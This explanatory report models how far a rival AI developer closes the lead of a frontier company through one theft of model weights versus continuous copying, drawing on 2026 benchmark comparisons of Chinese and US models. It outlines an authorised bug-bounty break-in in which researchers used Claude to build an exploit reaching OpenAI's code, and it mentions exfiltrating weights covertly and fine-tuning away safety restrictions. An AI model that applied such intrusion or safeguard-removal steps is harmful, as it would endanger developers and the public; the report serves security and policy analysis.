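# How far behind a rival stays when it copies a leading AI developer once or continuously

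## Leads, lags and what can be copied

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The frontier consists of the best models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones, and the company that built them has a lead over everyone else. A rival can shorten that lead by doing its own research or by copying. In a single theft, the rival takes one finished model and then loses access. In continuous copying, it keeps its access and takes each new model or research finding as it appears.

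In simple arithmetic, stealing one model affects a lead differently from copying every model. A single theft moves the rival forward once, and after that the gap depends on how fast each side works. A rival that copies continuously advances as the leader does, so the gap depends mostly on how long each copy takes. How well this holds in practice depends on what the rival copies and how one measures the gap.

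### What there is to copy

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers. Engineers call the numbers weights, or parameters, and together they determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

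Training sets a model's weights. The developer's software runs enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference comes afterwards, when the weights stay fixed and the model answers questions or works on tasks. Both take a vast number of multiplications, so developers run them on AI chips, which do many multiplications at once. A thief who takes the weights skips the training but still needs chips for inference.

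A model's weights are numbers that can be stored in a file. At one byte per number, a common format, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. With the right software, a copy performs as well as the original. The file does not include the data or code used to produce the model, and stealing it does not give the thief the developer's next model.

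Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a more efficient way to arrange the computation or the knowledge that an expensive approach fails. They help a rival build its own models. One insight may fit in a paragraph or a few lines of code. A developer's full stock is spread across many researchers' heads and a large body of code, so it is hard to copy all at once but also hard to secure.

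In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs, or answers, of a more capable one, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) explains. They need access to the stronger model's outputs but not its weights. Chinese organisations distil US models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to a review of more than 300 documents reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

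Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. The Chinese models in the comparisons below are all open-weight and the US models at the frontier are closed, so the question of stolen weights applies mainly to US companies.

### A break-in that reached the code

Outsiders cannot count the thefts from these companies, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. The public cases therefore set a minimum at best. In 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into OpenAI's internal code in an authorised test under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws.

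*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a route into the repository that began at OpenAI's public user forum, which ran on software called Discourse. Discourse processed uploaded images with an open-source tool that had a known flaw. The tool's developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to help write an attack that worked on their own copy of Discourse but failed on OpenAI's forum, which had an extra layer of protection. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which soon found a way around that protection.

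The researchers found login tokens on the forum's server. These are strings of characters that prove a user's identity to a website. Because of a configuration error in OpenAI's login system, some of the tokens also opened employees' ChatGPT accounts. The researchers could read files in OpenAI's main code repository through one of these accounts. The effort took under 72 hours, according to *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

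People familiar with the repository told the Wall Street Journal that it held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". It held no model weights, as 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, noted in a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The researchers read some files, proposed a harmless edit to a documentation page as proof of access, and stopped once they realised that they might be touching sensitive data. OpenAI's own review found only "limited" reading of its private code and of data about it. The company fixed the problem and paid the team 6,500 dollars. (The accounts disagree on the month: Deutscher gives June, 第一财经 and 张 give July.)

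Three people with AI subscriptions reached the place where a leading developer keeps many of its insights. The case is weak evidence about how secure the weights are, because the team stopped early and did not look for them. It is better evidence about how long access might last. The researchers' access ended because they reported it. A spy would have kept quiet and could have continued reading new code as OpenAI's engineers wrote it, until somebody noticed.

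### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

The lag, *L*, is the number of months since the leader was where the rival is now. The leader's lead is the same number. The capability gap, *G*, is the difference in ability between the two, in whatever units a test provides. If *C(t)* is the leader's ability in month *t*, the rival's ability is *C(t − L)*, and

$$G = C(t) - C(t - L)$$

The capability gap, *G*, is how much the leader has improved in the last *L* months. Catch-up time is how many months the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped improving. For a rival that relies only on its own research, this is *G* divided by the rival's monthly progress.

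An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. A rival copies everything the leader builds and always has it running six months after the leader finishes it. The leader gains 2 points a month on some scale of ability at first, and 4 points a month two years later. Without copying, the rival's own researchers could gain 1 point a month throughout.

| | Leader's monthly gain | Lag | Capability gap | Catch-up time |
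|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 points | 6 months | 12 points | 12 months |
| Two years later | 4 points | 6 months | 24 points | 24 months |

The lag is still six months, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time, so the capability gap has doubled, and so has the time the rival needs to catch up. The last column assumes that the rival loses its access on the day the leader stops. If the rival keeps its access, it needs only six months to catch up, which is how long the copies already on their way take to come into use.

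Few sources report both a rival's lag in time and its gap in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months and 8 points. Epoch AI earlier put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points. Both estimates imply roughly 2 points a month, so they show no acceleration comparable to that in the example.

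Relative measures of any kind are also open to objection. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. The argument is right about the danger, though it does not help determine who stays ahead. It means that a theft can do serious harm while barely changing the lag.

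### How far behind Chinese developers are

US companies have built every frontier model since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. On broad tests of released models, Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind in mid-2026. That range is a judgment based on several measurements that disagree.

The most careful of them come from governments. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It then borrowed a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

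$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting this to all the results gives each model one ability score, and the lag is how much earlier a US model first reached the same score. The scores also show the capability gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times as high.

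CAISI applied the same method to a model from another Chinese developer in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two independent writers, scaling01 and yaroslavvb, used a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and scaling01 also used Epoch's index.

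| Estimate by | Chinese model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five fields, some tests unpublished | about 8 |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Broad | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
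| scaling01 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

Most of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, and even a much weaker model looks close when scores are near the top of a test's range. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate of eight months to the two months implied by DeepSeek's selection. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but Epoch's long-run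 average is close to CAISI's figures.

Kimi K3 repeated the pattern. The day after its announcement, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Six days later, the British and US government institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest US models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that required a working attack on browser software, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 is near the frontier in some kinds of coding but well short of it in hacking, so a single figure for its lag would obscure that difference.

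Reports of near parity often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% difference between the best US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These percentages measure a capability gap. Converting them into a lag in months would require knowing how fast the leader's scores were rising.

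Epoch's four-month average lag since January 2026 is the gap between all open-weight models and all closed ones, whatever their country. It is close to the US-China gap only because the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

All these estimates count from public release, although the frontier includes unreleased models. Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that its employees had been using a version since 24 February, though possibly not the same version. Those six weeks would add substantially to a five-month lag. Chinese companies may hold models back too. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "quite possible" that they have very good models in private. In the same article, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the US lead at six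 to nine months, a judgment without a published method.

scaling01 also estimated something close to catch-up time, by extending the Chinese trend on Epoch's index until it reaches Mythos Preview's level. That happens in March 2027, eleven months after the model's announcement and about twice Kimi K3's lag on the same index. The projection is fragile, since Mythos Preview's score is itself a conversion from a different index. And the Chinese trend already includes whatever those companies gained by distillation, so a rival that lost access to US outputs might well need longer.

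The lag may have started to grow in the autumn. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship, partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in the report that The Business Times carried. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. These are forecasts and anonymous accounts, so they carry less weight than the test results from the summer.

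## After a single theft: how the lead grows back

After a single theft, the rival's lag shrinks on the day the copy starts working. It then usually grows again, because the leader keeps building models and the rival has nothing new to copy. Simple algebra gives the size of the drop and how much of it lasts.

### A model with constant speeds

Measure all progress in months of the leader's work, so that the leader advances one month per month by definition. The rival advances at its relative pace, *r*. At *r* = 0.5, it needs two months to cover what the leader covered in one. If the lag at the start is *L*<sub>0</sub> and nobody steals anything, then after *t* months the leader has moved on by *t* and the rival by *rt*, so the lag is

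$$L(t) = L_0 + (1-r)t$$

Now let the rival steal a model at *t* = 0. The model's age at theft is *A*: the leader finished it *A* months earlier and has made *A* months of progress since. The rival needs *d* months, the copying delay, to move the file, check it and get it running, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. When the copy starts working, the lag is therefore *A* + *d*. From then on the rival improves on the copy at its own pace, and the lag grows by 1 − *r* each month:

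$$L(t) = A + d + (1-r)(t-d) = A + rd + (1-r)t$$

In this example, *L*<sub>0</sub> = 7, *A* = 1, *d* = 2 and *r* = 0.5. The seven months is the measured average lag of Chinese models since 2023 on Epoch AI's index. The other three numbers are invented.

| Months after the theft | Lag without the theft | Lag with the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 (the copy starts working) | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |
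| 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 12 | 13 | 8 |
| 24 | 19 | 14 |

The lag falls to three months, then grows by half a month each month. It is back at seven after ten months and stands at eight after a year.

A thief that can run the copy but not improve it has *r* = 0. The lead then grows back at the frontier's full pace, and six months after the theft it has reached seven months.

### What the rival keeps

Ten months after the theft in the example, the lag is exactly where it started, and it is tempting to say that the theft has worn off. But without the theft the lag would have been twelve months by then. The difference between the two formulas is

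$$\bigl[L_0+(1-r)t\bigr]-\bigl[A+rd+(1-r)t\bigr]=L_0-A-rd$$

and *t* has dropped out. As long as *r* stays the same, the rival is five months closer than it would have been, whether one year has passed or ten. "The lead grows back" compares the lag with its value on the day of the theft. "The theft stops mattering" compares it with a world in which the theft never happened. In this model the first claim is true and the second is false.

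The term *rd* is the progress that the rival's own researchers would have made while their colleagues set up the copy. The copy makes that work redundant, although the saving is a little larger if some of the work also improves the copy. The rival gains nothing from a theft once *A* + *rd* reaches *L*<sub>0</sub>. For example, a rival with *r* = 0.5 gains nothing from stealing a model that is five months old and takes four months to set up, because the rival's own models would be as good by then.

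Five months of the leader's progress would have taken this rival ten months, so the theft lets it reach every later level of ability ten months sooner. In general, the rival gains (*L*<sub>0</sub> − *A* − *rd*)/*r* months, and slower rivals gain more. The table below varies *r* and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| *r* | Months until the lag is back at 7 | Permanent saving in lag | How much sooner the rival reaches later levels |
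|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 months | It never gets past the copy |
| 0.2 | 7 | 5.6 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.85 | about 29 | 4.3 months | about 5 months |
| 1 | Never | 4 months | 4 months |

This helps explain a remark in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Nevo, who directs a research centre at the think tank RAND, was answering the objection that newer models soon surpass a stolen one. He agreed that this matters for competition between countries, but thought a theft might still give "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". That is about right for a rival only seven months behind if it is also very slow, as in the row for *r* = 0.2, but otherwise it sounds like too much.

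But a very slow rival can also download the best open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a thief with *r* = 0 takes the model in the example. The copy is three months behind the leader when it starts working, and one month later the newest free download is just as good. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts for the same reason that a thief could sell frontier weights for much. The argument is weaker for particular skills. In hacking, Kimi K3 trailed the best US models by much more than its overall scores suggested, so a stolen model could stay useful for longer.

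Chinese developers belong near the bottom of the table. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best Chinese score rose by 17.6 points between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, or about 12 points a year, which puts *r* at about 0.85. Starting one model earlier, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, gives an *r* of 1.1. Both figures include gains from distillation and published research, so the companies' own pace is probably lower.

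At that pace, the lead would hardly grow back. A rival with *r* = 1 that cut its lag to three months would stay three months behind. The example's *r* = 0.5 therefore describes a rival whose progress has slowed, perhaps because it has lost access to chips or to US models' outputs.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rival in a fictional but quantified scenario. China's leading developer starts out about six months behind, and Chinese spies steal the US leader's newest model in February 2027. By August the Chinese developer has deployed the copy and trained it further, but the developer works at half the leader's pace, mainly for lack of computing power, and is two months behind. Under the constant-speed formula, six months at half pace would open up a three-month lag even if the stolen model were brand new and worked at once. Part of the difference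 is probably due to a remaining spy who passes on the designs of later models until the summer, which means the scenario is not a pure single theft.

### What weights reveal about how a model was made

The formula so far assumes that *r* stays fixed, but *r* would rise if the theft also taught the rival to build models as the leader does. In the example, if *r* were 0.8 from the day the copy starts working, the lag after a year would be five months instead of the eight months with *r* = 0.5.

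Banerjee writes that stolen weights reveal "the model architecture but not much else". The architecture is how many layers of arithmetic the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. In a discussion titled *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant explains how an engineer could recover much of this from the file of weights. The file lists the size of each block of weights, called a tensor, and probably a descriptive name. The sizes and their order suggest what each layer does. The file may not specify the activation function, a small fixed formula that the model applies between layers, but an engineer could try the standard ones and see which gives the best test results.

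An unusual architecture would be harder to reconstruct. Another participant guessed that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, a range too wide to be very informative. The same person thought the problem unrealistic, since a thief who could reach the weights could probably take important parts of the code too. Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that one cannot always infer the exact architecture from the weights, but he considered this a small obstacle compared with producing the weights.

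A rival that perfectly reconstructs the model's architecture still lacks most of the leader's algorithmic insights, such as how to mix the training data, which practice tasks work and which approaches failed. It can run the model but may not know how to train the next one.

Banerjee allows for some exceptions. One is online learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. If the leader's researchers used such a model every day, some of their methods could end up in its weights. Another is a model trained on the leader's internal documents. In both cases a thief could try to extract the secrets by questioning the stolen copy. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets already.

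A reader of Banerjee's post objected that current models cannot explain the insights behind their own training, and doubted that developers put such material into the training data. The reader also thought Banerjee might be underrating the file, which could reveal details of the architecture and perhaps some of the training data. Neither Banerjee nor the reader cites a test. Banerjee describes the post as a quick sketch, so it is better read as a list of possibilities than as evidence about any of them.

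Banerjee's last point is the most likely to matter today. *AI 2027* similarly assumes that code and algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal than weights, and that their theft is much harder to detect. The Hacktron break-in, which reached OpenAI's code but not its weights, is consistent with this. If code is easier to steal, a thief who has the weights may well have the code too. The rival could then progress faster after a theft, but this would be because of the code and notes, since the weights by themselves would add little to *r*.

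### Building on the copy

The permanent saving depends on the formula's assumption that the rival starts from the copy's level and improves on it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise claim that rivals may always be able to catch up by stealing weights, provided they are skilled enough to use the model and improve it further.

Fine-tuning is the most direct way. The rival trains the copy further on a modest amount of new data to adapt it to the rival's language, software or purposes. It can also train away the leader's safety restrictions, as both Nevo and Banerjee point out. Such training changes which tasks the copy will do more than how well it can do them, although longer training on hard tasks can also make it more capable.

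The rival can also distil the copy into a model of its own. It would want to do this if the stolen model were too expensive to run on its chips, or if its engineers found their own architecture easier to extend. Distillation is easier for a rival that holds the weights than for a customer. Nobody can cut off the rival's access, and for each word the copy produces, the rival can also record the probabilities of all the alternatives.

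Finally, the copy can generate training data for the rival's next model. A model trained to imitate the copy's answers becomes roughly as good as the copy, but no better. The rival can do better where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. It has the copy attempt each problem many times and trains the new model only on the successful attempts. *AI 2027* describes this loop as a main source of its fictional leader's progress. The loop requires a great deal of computing power, which the rival does not gain by stealing the model.

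Suppose none of this works, and the rival's own models develop as if the theft had never happened. The copy doesn't improve, so its lag is *A* + *t*, while the lag of the rival's own models is still *L*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *r*)*t*. In the example, both lags reach 13 months after a year. After that, the rival's own models are better than the copy, and the theft no longer reduces the rival's lag. If the rival can instead build all its later models on the copy, the benefit lasts indefinitely. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between, and nobody has published a measurement of where.

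Some commercial evidence suggests that a model loses value much faster than the capability its developer carries into later models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models and can easily switch between them. Within twelve weeks of its launch period, the median frontier model had lost half its share of revenue, and after a year it had lost about 96%. Newer models from other companies took four fifths of the lost share. The capability carried into later models lost roughly 40 to 50% of its value a year. A thief is certain to get the model's short-lived value, but it gets the longer-lasting value only if it can build on the copy.

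Market share exaggerates how fast a stolen model loses value, though. The OpenRouter market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before. The decline in share also depends on the use. A frontier model's share of programming halved in nine weeks, but Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation. A thief that wants to translate intercepted messages could find an old model good enough for years.

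### Where constant speed fails

The best available model improves in steps, and some steps are much larger than others. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above the two-month-old GPT-5 in October 2025. Six weeks later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro added another 2.8 points. A thief who took GPT-5 in early November would have had a three-month-old model almost level with the best on sale, but would have been about 3 points behind by the end of the month. The formula is right on average over several releases but can be wrong by months on any particular day.

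Steps also make *L*<sub>0</sub> harder to measure. A rival's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models, and scaling01 notes that counting from the lower-scoring model overstates the lag, while counting from the higher-scoring one understates it. Kimi K3, for example, falls between OpenAI models released in February and March 2026, so its measured lag on this index ranges from 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores and compare the lines.

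The leader's speed can also change. The rate of 14 points a year dates from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year. If a rival is seven months behind and keeps gaining 6 points a year while the leader speeds up from 6 to 14, the lag stays the same for the first seven months, because the rival is repeating progress that the leader made at the old speed. Over those months, the capability gap grows from 3.5 points to about 8. After that, the lag grows by more than half a month each month, so anyone watching only the lag would notice the leader's change in speed seven months late.

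A rival's speed can jump too when it adopts one good idea. DeepSeek's best score rose by 6.6 points in the 25 days between the releases of V3 and R1, its reasoning model. That is nearly six months of progress at the frontier's pace, more than the five months saved by the theft in the example. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models four months earlier, which showed everyone that the approach worked.

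After a theft, *r* could rise if the copy is good enough to do AI research itself, or fall if the rival is short of chips, since every chip that runs the copy is one fewer for experiments.

The saving may also fade when other knowledge leaks from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such leaks as closing a fixed share of the capability gap each month. After a theft closes most of the gap, the rival gains less from leaks, so its advantage over the no-theft case shrinks each month.

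## Continuous copying: why the lag settles at the copying delay

A rival that keeps its access can copy the leader's next model before the lead has grown back much. Its lag then rises and falls within a fixed range for as long as the copying continues. The lag is smallest when a new copy starts working, when it equals the age of the copied model, and its peak depends on how long the rival waits for the next copy.

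### The same model with repeated copies

The units are again months of the leader's work. The leader finishes a new model every *T* months, the release interval. The rival starts copying each model *A* months after the leader finishes it and has the copy running *d* months later, at a lag of *A* + *d*. The lag then grows by 1 − *r* a month, as it does after a single theft, but only for *T* months. By then the next copy is working and the lag is back at *A* + *d*. So from the first working copy onwards,

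$$A + d \;\le\; L(t) \;\le\; A + d + (1-r)T$$

Once a rival has its first copy running, its lag no longer depends on its starting lag, *L*<sub>0</sub>. A rival that began two years behind is then in the same position as one that began seven months behind.

In the earlier example, *A* = 1, *d* = 2 and *r* = 0.5. If the leader finishes a model every three months (*T* = 3, another invented number), copies start working in months 2, 5, 8 and so on. Each copy reduces the lag to three months, and the lag then grows to four and a half months before the next copy starts working.

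| Months after the first theft | Lag with no theft | Lag after a single theft | Lag with continuous copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 8 | 3 to 4.5 |
| 24 | 19 | 14 | 3 to 4.5 |

The single theft shortens this rival's lag by five months, no matter when the lag is measured. Continuous copying shortens it by 8.5 to 10 months after one year and by 14.5 to 16 months after two. This reduction keeps growing because the lag would keep growing without any theft but does not grow with continuous copying.

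With continuous copying, the rival's own pace matters much less than it does after a single theft. At *r* = 0, the lag ranges from 3 to 6 months, whereas a rival with the same *r* that stole only one model would be 25 months behind after two years. At *r* = 0.85, roughly the recent pace of Chinese developers, the range is 3 to about 3.5 months. It also matters less whether the rival can build on what it steals. If its engineers can run each copy but never improve it, the top of the range rises by 1.5 months.

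A chip shortage also hurts the rival less, because it skips every training run. OpenAI used more than 100,000 AI chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Copying limits the lag but does not always reduce it. A rival that starts only two months behind gains nothing at first from copies that are three months old. Its lag grows until the copies are better than its own models, and from then on its lag stays in the same range as other rivals'.

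The bottom of the range also stays the same if the leader speeds up, although the capability gap then grows.

### Slow copies and missed copies

The rival can copy every model even if the copying delay is longer than the release interval. Suppose each copy takes five months and the leader still finishes a model every three. The rival starts each copy before the previous one is finished. The models arrive later, and the lag ranges from 6 to 7.5 months.

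Throughput, the number of models the rival can copy in a given time, is a separate limit. Suppose the rival must smuggle files out slowly to avoid notice, over a hidden connection that carries one model at a time. Moving a model takes five months and setting it up takes one more, so *d* = 6. If the rival copies every model in order, it starts a copy every five months, while the leader finishes a model every three. Each model therefore waits two months longer to be copied than the one before it, and the lag grows without limit.

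The rival does better if it skips some models. If it copies every second one, it starts a copy every six months, and each model is only a month old when copying starts. This six-month interval replaces *T* in the formula, and the lag runs from 7 to 10 months. If the connection could carry two files at once, the lag would run from 7 to 8.5 months.

A rival with *r* = 0.5 that can shorten either the copying delay *d* or the interval between copies, but not both, should usually shorten the delay. Cutting *d* by a month lowers the whole range of the lag by a month, while cutting the interval by a month lowers only the top of the range, by half a month.

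### If the weights change every day

In *AI 2027*, the leader builds a system called Agent-2 that trains almost without pause, and its weights change every day. If a rival could copy each day's version, its lag would grow by only half a day between copies, so the range would shrink to a single number, *A* + *d*. Starting from that day's weights would also bring *A* close to zero. The lag would then settle at *d*, the time the rival needs to get a copy working, which is two months in the example.

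The rival may be unable to copy a file of several terabytes every day. If it needed a week to move each version, *T* would become one week and the lag would vary by three and a half days, which hardly changes the result.

A rival that reads the leader's code as engineers write it is in a similar position, with almost no wait between findings. Its delay is longer, though, because it has to train a model before the code is of much use.

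### How often new frontier models appear

Release intervals have shrunk quickly, though developers have not reached daily updates. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto found that the average time between Anthropic's flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. Counting releases from all seven developers together, the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. The combined figure would matter only to a rival able to copy from all seven.

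Counts like these overstate how often the frontier moves, because many flagships are not their developer's best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rates it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which came out six weeks earlier. A rival that already had a copy of Fable 5 would have lost little by skipping Opus 5.

Anthropic's most capable line gives a better estimate of the interval between models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The average interval is 72 days, or 2.4 months, so the example's three months is a little long. With an interval of 2.4 months, the range is 1.2 months wide at *r* = 0.5 and about eleven days wide at *r* = 0.85. Unless a rival can copy very quickly, its lag already depends more on *A* and *d* than on how often the leader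 finishes a model.

Real intervals between models are also uneven. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose in December 2024, at the end of March 2025 and again in mid-April, after waits of 96, 104 and 16 days. A rival at half the leader's pace would fall another 1.7 months behind during the longest wait and about a week during the shortest. A long gap between models therefore raises the top of the range for a while.

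### Counting only finished models

The formula counts work the leader has done on a model it has not finished yet. Someone who wants to know which country or company can use the best system today may prefer to compare finished models, which can give quite a different answer.

In the example, each copy starts working on the day the leader finishes its next model, so the rival is then three months of work behind the leader's best finished model. The rival improves its copy while the leader's finished model stays the same, which shrinks the gap to a month and a half before the next round. If the leader instead released a model every six months, the rival's copy would start working halfway between two releases. For the next three months, the rival would have a copy of the best finished model in the world plus its own improvements, and it would fall behind again when the leader finished its next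 model.

| What counts as the leader's progress | Rival's position if *T* = 3 | Rival's position if *T* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All work, finished or not | 3 to 4.5 months behind | 3 to 6 months behind |
| Finished models only | 1.5 to 3 months behind | Between 4.5 months behind and 1.5 months ahead |

So a copier with some research ability of its own can have the best finished model for a time without ever overtaking the leader's research. An observer who saw only finished models might conclude that the leader had lost its lead, but that conclusion would prove wrong within three months.

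In practice, a model has no exact finishing date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions snapshots of the model taken at various points in training. The company tested an early version for 24 hours, then opened it to wide internal use six weeks before publishing results for the final version. If the leader's staff can already use an early version, it makes sense to count at least some of the unfinished work.

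### Copying released models but not internal ones

A developer usually has its model before anyone else does. If the rival can copy only what the developer has released, the wait before release counts towards *A*.

There are reasons to expect this kind of partial access. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, judge that a model in internal use would be no easier for an outsider to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. They also collected developers' disclosures about how long they had models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before release, and GPT-5 for at least the three weeks that outside testers had it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* adds Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to its 2025 list of models apparently in internal use before release, but doesn't say for how long.

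Suppose the rival in the example starts copying each model one month after its release. If the developer held the model for six weeks before release, as with Mythos Preview, *A* is 2.5 months and the lag runs from 4.5 to 6 months. If the developer held it for six months, as with GPT-4, the lag runs from 9 to 10.5 months. The rival starts only seven months behind, so the copies would be useless for about four months, until it had fallen further behind on its own.

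Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A rival that could copy only released models would have missed Model 2. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later, so such a rival might not have had to wait long for something better than Mythos 5.

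A developer could also release a weaker version and keep the full one to itself. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to do this, partly to protect the full model from distillation. In the formula, a weakened model is equivalent to an old one, with its age measured from when the developer first had an equally good model in-house.

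It is uncertain whether the wait will grow. As far as the disclosures show, it has been shorter for recent models than for GPT-4. But Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them could help competitors. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Others pointed to pressures to release, including the need to earn money from the models and the habit of boasting about them. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, but Model 2 shows that at least one company already holds back a stronger model.

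A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains. A rival that needs a customer's account has to wait until the release reaches a customer it can impersonate or recruit.

Public comparisons count from release, so they would put the rival with the six-week wait 3 to 4.5 months behind, when the true range is 4.5 to 6 months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that it may be especially difficult to judge how capable the best unreleased models are.

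*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a fixed wait of this kind in a mathematical model of two competing firms. Neither firm copies, but each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys it. If one firm works at full speed and the other at half speed, the faster firm gains half a month of lead for every month before the slower one can notice, or three months of lead over a six-month wait. Continuous copying of internal models would limit this advantage to what the leader gains during the copying delay.

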